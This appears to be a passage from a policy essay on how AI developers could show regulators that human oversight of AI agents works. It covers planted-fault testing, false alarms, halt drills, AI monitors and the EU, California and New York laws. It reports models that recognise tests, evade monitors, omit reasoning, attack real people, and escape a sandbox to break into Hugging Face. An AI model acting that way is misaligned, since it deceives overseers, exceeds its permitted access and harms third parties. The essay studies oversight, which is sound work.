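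One person cannot check every action of an AI agent that acts thousands of times an hour. If the agent takes 5,000 actions an hour and each takes 30 seconds to check, one reviewer can check 120 an hour, and checking them all would take 42 reviewers working without a break. If one of the 5,000 actions is harmful, a reviewer who checks 120 at random has a 2.4% chance of seeing it. Suppose a filter instead picks out the 120 most suspicious actions. If it includes the harmful one 90% of the time, and the reviewer recognises it in 80% of those cases, the chance of catching it rises to 72%. But the reviewer then depends on the filter, and may find the action only after the agent has carried it out.

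Slowing the agent down would not always help. Manheim and Homewood point out that real-time oversight of AI-written changes to complex software means little, because even the software's developers often do not understand the effects of a change. Control over a fast agent therefore has to come mostly from limits that people set in advance, much as in the December draft on weapons. A company can restrict the files the agent may open, cap the money it may spend, and require a person's approval for any action that cannot be undone. These limits satisfy Manheim and Homewood's definition of control. A law that defined human control as approval of each action would either ban the agent or lead its reviewers to approve actions without judging them.

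The last case is a model that a company uses only internally, for example to write its software and carry out research. In some ways this is the easiest system to oversee, because the staff know it better than anyone, the company owns the computers it runs on, and no customer depends on it staying available. The difficulty is the company's intentions, since it might have complete control of the model and still use it for a purpose that the public would reject. The same managers decide how much to spend on oversight, how much freedom to give the model and how quickly they need results, and everyone outside the company relies on their judgement without being able to see it.

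The law also requires least of AI that companies use internally. Article 14 can apply to a system that a company builds for itself, but only if its purpose is on the high-risk list, and writing the company's own software is not on that list. A duty that begins when a product goes on sale would not cover a model used only inside the company. If lawmakers are worried about loss of control, the duty has to begin when a company starts to rely on the model, and someone outside the company has to be able to check the evidence.

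### How well people perform the role

Ben Green's review of 41 policies on government algorithms suggests that the clerk and the driver are typical. Some of the policies restrict decisions made without human involvement, some require that officials keep discretion to overrule the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" human input. All of them assume that people can spot an algorithm's mistakes, but Green found that the research mostly contradicts this. People defer to wrong advice, and they override good advice, sometimes in ways that add their own bias. Explaining the algorithm's output or training its users has not reliably solved either problem.

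Green also argues that a weak overseer can be worse than none. A city that would not let an unreliable algorithm decide who stays in jail may adopt it if a judge has the final word. The judge's presence makes the algorithm acceptable without improving it, and shifts the blame from the people who bought it to the judge who used it.

His remedy would reverse the usual order by requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its proposed human oversight will work, before adopting one. The public could then review that case before the agency went ahead. Without that evidence, the agency could not rely on human oversight as its safeguard.

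Newer experiments mostly support Green. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20% right and the most experienced about 46%, though the most experienced could normally read scans of that kind. The study was small and nobody's health depended on the answers, so the exact figures may not carry over to a hospital.

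The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) ran a larger test, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, in which about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. They were as likely to follow the advice when the AI discriminated as when its designers had made it fair. Article 14 is supposed to prevent harms such as discrimination, and deployers would assign people like these professionals to prevent them.

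Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is discouraging for oversight of advanced systems, since companies deploy them largely because they outperform people. But the experiments measured average performance, and oversight is often meant to prevent rare disasters. An overseer who makes a system slightly less accurate in ordinary use could still be worth having if they catch a catastrophic error.

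Better design can help. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the system produces a short list of answers, with a guaranteed probability that the list contains the right one. If the list has only one answer, that answer is used automatically; otherwise a person chooses from the list. For certain tasks, this has produced more accurate decisions than letting the person choose any answer. The method leaves people the cases where their judgement can help, but it works only when the possible answers are known in advance, as with a set of diagnoses, and nobody can list everything an AI agent might do.

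### How much vagueness remains

Each account of human control makes the idea clearer, and each still depends on a word that somebody has to interpret.

| Account | What it requires | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 weapons draft | Human judgement and control, with limits on targets, area and time | Whether the control is "context-appropriate" |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Behaviour that responds to people's moral reasons, and a person who understands and answers for it | Which reasons are relevant |
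| Manheim and Homewood | A documented case that control and oversight are enough for the risk | What is enough |
| Sterz and colleagues | An overseer with power, knowledge, self-control and the right intentions | How much of each is sufficient |
| Article 14 | A design that lets people oversee the system effectively | What is "effective" and proportionate |

"Human control" is therefore no easier to define in general than "AI". The second premise is too optimistic if it means that lawmakers can avoid a problem of definition by regulating control instead of the technology, because what counts as adequate control is also vague.

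Requiring proof of human oversight still leaves a vague term, "meaningful control," but that vagueness is easier to reduce than the vagueness in a definition of AI. A developer can make a specific claim about a specific system, such as that two trained employees can halt an agent within 60 seconds, and that the agent cannot spend more than $10,000 in that time. An outsider can check both parts. An official still has to decide whether a possible loss of $10,000 is acceptable, but governments also make judgments about acceptable harm for bridges and medicines. A training threshold of 10²⁵ operations is just as exact, but it doesn't show what anyone could do if the model misbehaved.

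A claim like this is possible only when people can name the harm and say how quickly it would happen. They can do both for an agent that pays invoices. For a general-purpose model with thousands of uses, the developer has to choose which harms to make claims about, and the official has to judge whether the list is complete. Measuring how fast the staff respond can't settle either question.

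## How a developer could show that oversight works

A company whose AI agent pays invoices might tell a regulator that two trained employees can catch and stop a fraudulent payment. Its evidence could range from a signed form to an experiment lasting several weeks. The fifth premise is that developers can produce evidence good enough for an outsider to judge such a claim. They can already do this for narrow claims about catching and stopping particular faults. The premise is much weaker for models that may behave differently when tested.

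### From checklist to experiment

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect tests of compliance with Article 14 of the EU's AI Act to fall somewhere between a checklist and an experiment. An auditor using a checklist would accept documents and equipment as proof of oversight. In an experiment, where only performance would count, the two employees would watch the agent for a set period while it attempted some bad payments, and the auditor would count how many they noticed and how many they stopped in time.

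A checklist costs little, but auditors could keep adding items, such as the length of shifts or the overseers' qualifications, with no clear point at which to stop. An experiment costs far more because someone trained in psychology or a similar field has to design it and interpret the results. Those results may not carry over from paying invoices to sorting job applications, or even to next month's version of the same agent. Nobody has settled whether a software update or a change of staff should require a new test.

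Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the result is unclear. That makes sense for the many ordinary systems that Article 14 covers. A regulator has less reason to skip the experiment for frontier models, because there are few of them and wrongly passing one could do much more harm.

They also warn that without concrete standards, a company can claim afterward that almost any arrangement was the best possible. Experiments have the same weakness if the company chooses the pass mark after seeing its score, so the regulator has to set the mark first.

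The right experiment depends on what the overseers are supposed to achieve. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways oversight can be effective, each more demanding than the last. First, people can take over when the system fails, which a timed drill can test. Second, they can detect the system's errors and override them, which testers can measure by planting faults. Third, people and the system together can outperform either alone, which testers can check by comparing people alone, the system alone and the two together. A developer trying to prevent disasters mainly needs evidence of the first two.

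### Planted faults

Suppose testers slip 300 fraudulent invoices into the agent's work and the employees catch every one. This doesn't prove that they never miss any. If they miss a share m of such faults, their chance of catching all 300 is (1 − m)³⁰⁰. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect score, the testers set that chance at 5%:

(1 − m)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

m ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

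If about 300 trials produce no misses, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so they would need about 3,000 trials without a miss to show a miss rate below 0.1%.

One miss in the 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%. With one miss allowed, the testers would need roughly 475 trials to bring the limit back to 1%.

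Whether a 1% miss rate is good enough depends on the harm and the volume. If the agent handles a million payments a month and 1,000 of them are fraudulent, a 1% miss rate lets ten through each month. A company can absorb ten fraudulent payments, but if each miss could cause a disaster, even 0.1% would be far too high.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and alike. If the testers made their 300 invoices from ten templates, an employee who recognises a template will catch all thirty copies. The test is then closer to ten trials than 300, and shows only that the miss rate is below about 26%. If the invoices instead represent ten separate kinds of fraud with thirty examples each, the upper limit on the miss rate for any one kind is about 10%.

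The employees also have to work as they would on an ordinary day. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A test full of faults will therefore make overseers look better than they are. Airports reduce this problem by inserting false pictures of weapons into the X-rays of real luggage during normal shifts. An AI developer could do the same, but it would take time. At one planted fault per thousand actions, a test with 3,000 faults would require three million actions. An agent that performs 5,000 actions an hour would need about 25 days of continuous work to complete them.

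The choice of faults can matter more than their number. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) describes a study in which the same AI monitor missed less than 1% of sabotage attempts from a standard set but 23% from a set the researchers had prepared more carefully. A developer that writes its own test could honestly report the lower figure, so someone else should choose the faults.

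### False alarms

An employee who flagged every payment would catch every planted fault and be useless. The regulator therefore also needs to know how often overseers flag harmless actions. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, and reviewers catch 90% of the harmful actions but wrongly flag 5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 actions:

harmful actions flagged = 100 × 0.90 = 90

harmless actions flagged = 99,900 × 0.05 = 4,995

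share of flags that are real = 90 ÷ (90 + 4,995) ≈ 1.8%

About one flag in 56 is real, even though the reviewers are right about 95% of the time. Investigating every flag at five minutes each would take about 424 hours, more than a working week for ten people. Someone who has just dismissed fifty false alarms will probably look less carefully at the next one, so the 90% figure is of little use unless the testers measured it under that workload.

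A second check of the same quality, applied only to the flagged actions, would leave 81 real flags and about 250 false ones. Nearly one in four flags would then be real, but nine more harmful actions would get through. These figures hold only if the two reviewers make unrelated mistakes. If the same unusual but legitimate invoices look suspicious to both, the second check will remove few false alarms.

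A company can tolerate many false alarms if pausing the agent does little harm. Delaying an invoice payment by an hour hardly matters, so the agent could wait every time someone flags one. Pausing for every flag is harder with an agent that defends a network during an attack.

The result also depends on knowing that 1 action in 1,000 is harmful. Testers know this rate because they planted the faults, but nobody knows it in ordinary use, where harmful actions that everyone missed can't be counted.

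Most importantly, both calculations assume that the AI system behaves the same way in testing as in use. If its misbehaviour in use is rarer or subtler than the faults in the test, the miss rate and false-alarm rate measured in the test will not apply.

### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen engineers wrote software to detect emissions tests, but a language model can recognize a test without anyone programming it to. Its training data include descriptions of AI tests, and test scenarios often contain clues such as invented company names or unusually convenient opportunities to misbehave.

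The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests frontier models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes an alignment test in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was being evaluated in 96% of cases. (Alignment means that a model acts as its developer intends.)

If a model misbehaves in none of 300 such cases, the earlier formula seems to put its rate of misbehaviour below 1%. But if the model shows signs of suspecting a test in 96% of them, only about 12 cases are free of such signs, and those 12 alone show only that the rate is below about 22%. The other 288 are still evidence, since a model can suspect a test without changing its behaviour. Their value depends on how much the suspicion affects what the model does.

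That effect is poorly understood. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2. Investigators examined the model's internal workings, and an AI judge scored the results. In 43% of the transcripts, the judge linked signs of test awareness to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how the awareness changed those choices, or even whether it made the model behave better or worse.

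Experts with unusually good access can also disagree about what test results mean. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 but disagreed about whether better training or awareness of being tested explained the improvement. A regulator could not have settled that question from the test scores alone.

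Awareness of testing can also make behaviour worse. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Otherwise a developer could excuse any bad result by saying the model knew the situation was not real.

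Developers can make tests more like ordinary work. OpenAI, for example, replays records of real programming sessions to see how a new model would act in them. Researchers can also suppress the internal signals that appear when a model classifies a situation as a possible test, then run the test again. Anthropic did this with an older model in 2025, and misbehaviour rose in some of the tests. Comparing the results gives a regulator an estimate of how much the original scores might overstate how well the model behaves, though it covers only the signals that researchers have found.

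### Reasoning that no longer shows

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and overseers now rely on it. If an agent's notes contain a plan to hide a mistake, a monitor can flag it before the agent acts. AISI uses "monitorability" to mean the extent to which monitors can catch a system's misbehaviour. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties it depends on are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

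One of these properties is that the model needs to write down its reasoning. AISI gave models mathematics problems and did not let them show their working. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty. A model that can solve such problems without writing down its reasoning can probably do some planning that way too, although solving a mathematics problem is not the same as planning harm.

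Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to, but they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. The finding covers only explicit instructions, and AISI gave no figures on how often models do anything similar in ordinary use. In simulated tests with weak protection, recent models more often evaded a monitor that could see their actions but not their reasoning, although the monitor still caught nearly all of the most complicated attempts.

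AISI concludes that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. A developer's proof of oversight may therefore no longer be valid when the developer releases a new model. If a monitor that reads reasoning catches 299 of 300 planted faults with this year's model, that score is little evidence of how well the monitor would work on a successor that writes down less of its reasoning.

Visible reasoning and activity logs also help people investigate an incident afterwards. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) observes that models are still fairly bad at hiding what they do, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence. He argues that developers should protect the systems that record and display this evidence as carefully as any other critical security system, because records are little use if the agent they describe can alter them. A regulator who receives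 a log as proof should ask for the same protection.

### Anthropic's risk report

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models pose a low risk of catastrophe. The part on misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims that its developer did not intend, rests on eight claims. Several concern the models, for instance that they are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Others concern what would happen if something went wrong. Anthropic considers it "likely" that its safeguards would limit catastrophic harm from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in certain situations. It considers this only "somewhat likely" for severe misalignment that affects everything a model does without anyone knowing. Anthropic is therefore least confident in its safeguards in the situation where it would need them most, though it also considers that situation very unlikely.

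According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" in the report, and disclosed that a safeguard against help with chemical and biological weapons had a gap that the company didn't notice for eleven months. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this. But a documented safeguard can be missing in practice for most of a year, which is a good argument for testing safeguards regularly.

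METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk in July had probably been low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

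In Clymer and colleagues' terms, METR accepted an argument from weakness but was unconvinced by the argument from control. A duty to demonstrate oversight requires the argument from control, so on METR's assessment Anthropic would probably have failed that duty, even though METR considered its models low-risk. How fast models improve determines whether the fault would lie in the company's evidence or in the duty. Developers have to make the argument from weakness again for every stronger model, and at some point it will stop being true.

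METR could disagree with Anthropic but had no power to reject anything. The models had already been in use for months, so a negative verdict would have embarrassed the company without stopping any of them. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication, though it removed nothing.

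Anthropic's own rules might once have filled this gap. Nathan Calvin of Encode, discussed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), criticises the company for abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. He has a point, since a fixed commitment can turn out to require the wrong test and binds only the company that made it. A regulator could revise its tests and apply them to every developer.

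METR had much more access for a second assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. A regulator with a legal right to see everything could read the redacted evidence, but would face the same uncertainty about how to interpret it.

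### OpenAI's halt order

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of auditing AI companies, because they seldom make structured claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. OpenAI has made at least one such claim. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how the company protects its models from training to release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, whether or not the researcher who wrote the program included a way to stop it. The models also stop if the central system fails.

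An inspector could check the 35 seconds with a stopwatch. But the order to halt comes at the end of a longer process, and an incident on 20 September shows how long that process can take. An OpenAI agent in training gained limited access to the internet through a configuration fault. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run ended two and a half hours after the review began.

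An agent that takes 5,000 actions an hour would take about 50 in 35 seconds, but up to 14,000 over the whole September incident. A faster switch would have shortened the incident only slightly, so a regulator should time the whole process, from the first harmful action to the halt. The staff may have had good reasons to let the run continue, such as finding out what the agent was doing. OpenAI has since shortened the process for this fault by automatically stopping a training job when a monitor detects that the model has reached the internet.

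OpenAI also wants to produce safety cases. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September, proposes requiring developers to document their safety arguments before they continue any major run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. This requirement would apply much earlier than a rule on products and would cover models that never go on sale. OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and admits that making one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard. Its present guidelines are therefore a step towards demonstrating oversight, but an outsider could not yet treat them as complete proof.

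Unlike METR, OpenAI's reviewers can stop a model's training or release. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before its release. If the evidence falls short, the company may halt training or withhold the model. After the September incident, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

However, the people who can reject the evidence work for the company or sit on its board. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. Outside organisations test the most capable models before release, but the leaders still decide. The leaders are also responsible for keeping up with competitors, much as the Ministry of Defence team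 that accepted the Nimrod safety case was also responsible for keeping the fleet in the air.

OpenAI seems to see that problem and, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), has called for common rules requiring every developer to show that its safeguards are adequate before its models pass agreed levels of ability. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The proposal leaves open where the threshold lies and how a developer would pass, the two things a regulator would most need to know.

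### Oversight by other AI systems

Developers already rely on AI for most monitoring. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity after discovering that Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan picked out 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. A person spending five minutes on each of those records and working 2,000 hours a year would have needed more than 380 years.

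A law requiring people to read everything would therefore make oversight worse. Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as people monitoring a system and intervening, which technology may support. By that definition, an AI monitor counts as part of human oversight if people decide what it looks for, can check its work, and receive its alarms in time to act. An automatic halt can also count, because people chose its triggers in advance. A company that uses one model to monitor another and reads only a monthly summary has automated the oversight itself.

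Checking the monitor's work is the difficult part. Anthropic's wide search found the four incidents it already knew about and no others as serious. That is encouraging, but if the four are treated as planted faults, finding all of them shows only that the miss rate is below about 53%, at 95% confidence. An earlier AI search had overlooked a set of records that included one of the four. Anthropic found those records in August while collecting material that METR, an outside organization, had requested.

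People could also check a random sample of the actions that a monitor passes, but the sample would have to be very large. In the false-alarm example, 10 of the 94,915 unflagged actions are harmful. A reviewer who reads 1,000 of those actions at random has about a 10% chance of seeing a harmful one, and needs to read about 24,600 for a 95% chance. Finding a weak monitor by planting faults takes much less work.

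Planted faults are less useful for revealing blind spots that a monitor shares with an agent from the same model family, because human testers may not think to plant the faults that both would overlook. Using a monitor from another company, or an older and better-understood model, reduces this risk. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. For now, a regulator should treat a monitor's score as a measure of how well that monitor catches the faults it was tested on, and be wary of extending the score to other faults.

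Anthropic's risk report includes Claude's review of the company's risk assessment. This review may well catch errors that tired employees would miss, but it cannot replace an independent review, because the assessment concerns whether Claude models are trustworthy.

### Overseers who lose practice

Evidence about overseers can also go out of date while the AI system stays the same, because people can lose skills they don't practice. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automating routine work leaves people to handle the rare and difficult cases while taking away the practice that would prepare them for those cases.

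In 2014 Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with much of the automation switched off. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, but many had trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position or recognising that an instrument had failed. Overseeing AI depends on this kind of thinking rather than on manual skill, because the difficulty is in knowing when to press a stop button.

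More recent evidence comes from a study of four Polish clinics where doctors had begun to use AI to find growths in the bowel (Budzyń et al., 2025). Doctors found at least one growth of the relevant kind in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it a few months afterwards. The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a heavier workload or different patients could explain some of the fall. But the doctors were experienced specialists, and their detection rate fell within months.

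Engineers who review AI-written software face a similar risk if they seldom write any themselves. A team that scores well on planted faults in January may do worse by December, so a developer should have to repeat the test, partly with AI assistance switched off. It could also set aside some work for people to do unaided, as airlines do with simulator training. This costs money and slows the work, and a company under competitive pressure will be tempted to drop it.

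Overseers may also improve if they see many faults and learn what they missed. A regulator doesn't have to predict whether they will get better or worse overall, as long as it can see the results of repeated tests.

### What a regulator could ask for today

Some outside scrutiny is already practical. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that they use internally. With legal authority, a regulator could ask a frontier developer for the following:

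- Halt drills on dates that the regulator chooses, timed from the first harmful action. These would show that the staff can stop the system, but not that they would decide to stop it in a real case, when a halt might cost millions.
- A timeline of every known incident, with the moments of detection, human review and halt. Incidents that nobody detected would be missing from it.
- Results from planted faults that outsiders chose, in tests that the developer registered beforehand, with miss rates and false-alarm rates for each kind of fault. Even 3,000 trials without a miss would leave open how the overseers would do with a kind of fault that nobody had thought of.
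- The number of alarms each reviewer handles in a shift, and how long they spend on each. A reasonable workload makes careful review possible, but reviewers could still approve everything out of habit.
- Repeated tests of the same staff, with and without AI assistance. These would reveal a loss of skill only after it had begun.
- The share of safety tests in which the model showed signs of recognising a test, and a comparison of its behaviour with and without those signs. A model could recognise a test without any sign that researchers know how to find.
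- Measurements, for each new model, of how much it can do without writing its reasoning down. These would show how much a monitor might fail to see, but not what the model does with that ability.
- Full access for an independent reviewer who can publish conclusions without the developer's consent. The reviewer might still find, as METR did, that the best evidence supports more than one interpretation.

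## Whether the older evidence applies to AI

A regulator can ask for this evidence only if a law gives it the power. Laws in Europe, California and New York already make AI developers write plans for managing risk, but none requires an official to approve a frontier developer's plan before its model goes on sale. These laws are too new for anyone to know whether they reduce harm, so legislators still have to rely on evidence from other industries, whose hazards, firms and regulators differ from those in AI.

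### Plans that AI laws already require

The EU's AI Act contains two planning duties. Article 9 covers high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications. The developer must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, take measures against them, test the system, and keep revising this work while the system is in use. The remaining risk must be acceptable, and for most systems the developer itself judges whether it is. National authorities can demand the documents later and order an unsafe system off the market. The EU postponed both Article 9 and Article 14, its provision on human oversight, so neither applies yet.

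The other duty covers general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. Most of the largest developers have agreed to meet it by following a 2025 code of practice, although Meta declined to sign. Signatories must send the European Commission's AI Office a framework for managing severe risks and a report on each model that explains why the risk is acceptable. The Office does not have to approve the report before the model is released, but the Commission can later demand changes or have the model withdrawn. The Commission has held these powers only since 2 August 2026, so it has had little time to use them.

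California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires large frontier developers to publish a framework on ten subjects, ranging from how the company decides that a model has dangerous abilities to how it manages a model that gets around oversight inside the company. The developer must follow its framework and publish a report with each new model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services, which usually prepares for earthquakes and wildfires, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

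Nobody in California can reject a framework for being too weak. A company can weaken its own framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Only the attorney general can sue over a violation, for up to $1 million. The bill's maximum was once $10 million, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the amendments. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, giving an auditing industry time to grow, according to another Assembly analysis. The final law only requires developers to describe their approach to using outside assessors.

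Under SB 53, if an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to their dismissal, the developer must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. The law places no comparably heavy burden of proof on a developer that claims its models are under control.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies most of California's SB 53, including its compute and revenue thresholds. But it puts a new office in the Department of Financial Services in charge of administering the law. The office can write further rules and charges large developers for the office's costs. Companies must report serious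 incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

To build or operate a frontier model in New York, a large developer must also file a disclosure statement and pay its share of those costs. This resembles a licence, but the statement must list owners, addresses and contact details, and the act sets no safety test for the office to apply before accepting it.

| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: general-purpose models | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
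|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the company writes** | Risk management records | Framework and model reports, under the code | Framework and model reports | Framework and model reports |
| **Who reads it** | National authorities on request, and outside assessors for some systems | The AI Office | The public; the Office of Emergency Services receives summaries on internal use | The public; the new state office receives summaries on internal use |
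| **Who can reject it before release** | Outside assessors, for some systems | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| **Largest penalty** | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| **Position in December 2026** | Postponed until December 2027 or later | Commission able to enforce since August | In force since January | In force from January 2027 |

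A company with yearly revenue of $20 billion would risk a European fine of up to $600 million. California's maximum fine is $1 million, which the same company takes in about every 26 minutes. Repeated violations would cost more, and a lawsuit brings bad publicity, but the Californian fine alone gives the company little reason to delay a profitable release.

The American laws also penalise a company for breaking its own promises, which makes precise promises risky. A developer that promises to stop any agent within 60 seconds violates the law if it takes 90, but if it promises to respond "appropriately", the state would struggle to show a violation.

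### Whether OpenAI followed its own framework

A dispute of this kind arose a month after SB 53 took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required special safeguards against misalignment for such a model and that OpenAI had released it without them.

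In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that a model needed the safeguards only if it also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI called its framework's wording ambiguous and said its tests and internal experts had not found such autonomy in the model. But it also said it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

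The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. If it sued and the court accepted OpenAI's reading, the state would have to prove that the model had an ability that OpenAI says nobody can yet measure properly. Under a duty to demonstrate oversight, OpenAI would have had to show before release either that the model lacked the ability or that the safeguards worked, so the ambiguity in the framework OpenAI wrote would have counted against it.

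Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described SB 53's minimum as adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it. That is a little unfair, since the law prescribes the subjects the plan must cover, but it accurately describes how much freedom the company has over the content.

### The Hugging Face break-in

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* summarises OpenAI's account of a July 2026 test of how well some of its models could hack, with the filters that normally prevent cyberattacks switched off. The test environment could reach the internet only through an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models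 and data, might hold the answers to their test, and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods.

Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. A faster stop button at OpenAI would have made no difference, because nobody there knew there was anything to stop.

KQED reports that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state. That is probably right, although the statute is less clear than the report suggests. Three of the law's four kinds of reportable incident require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

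The fourth kind excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", and KQED treats OpenAI's test as one of these. But OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, and deceiving OpenAI's staff is a different behaviour. A lawyer could argue either side, and under SB 53 the company that lost control is the first to decide whether it must report.

California began a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, missed or ignored signs that agents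 had got out. It also states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

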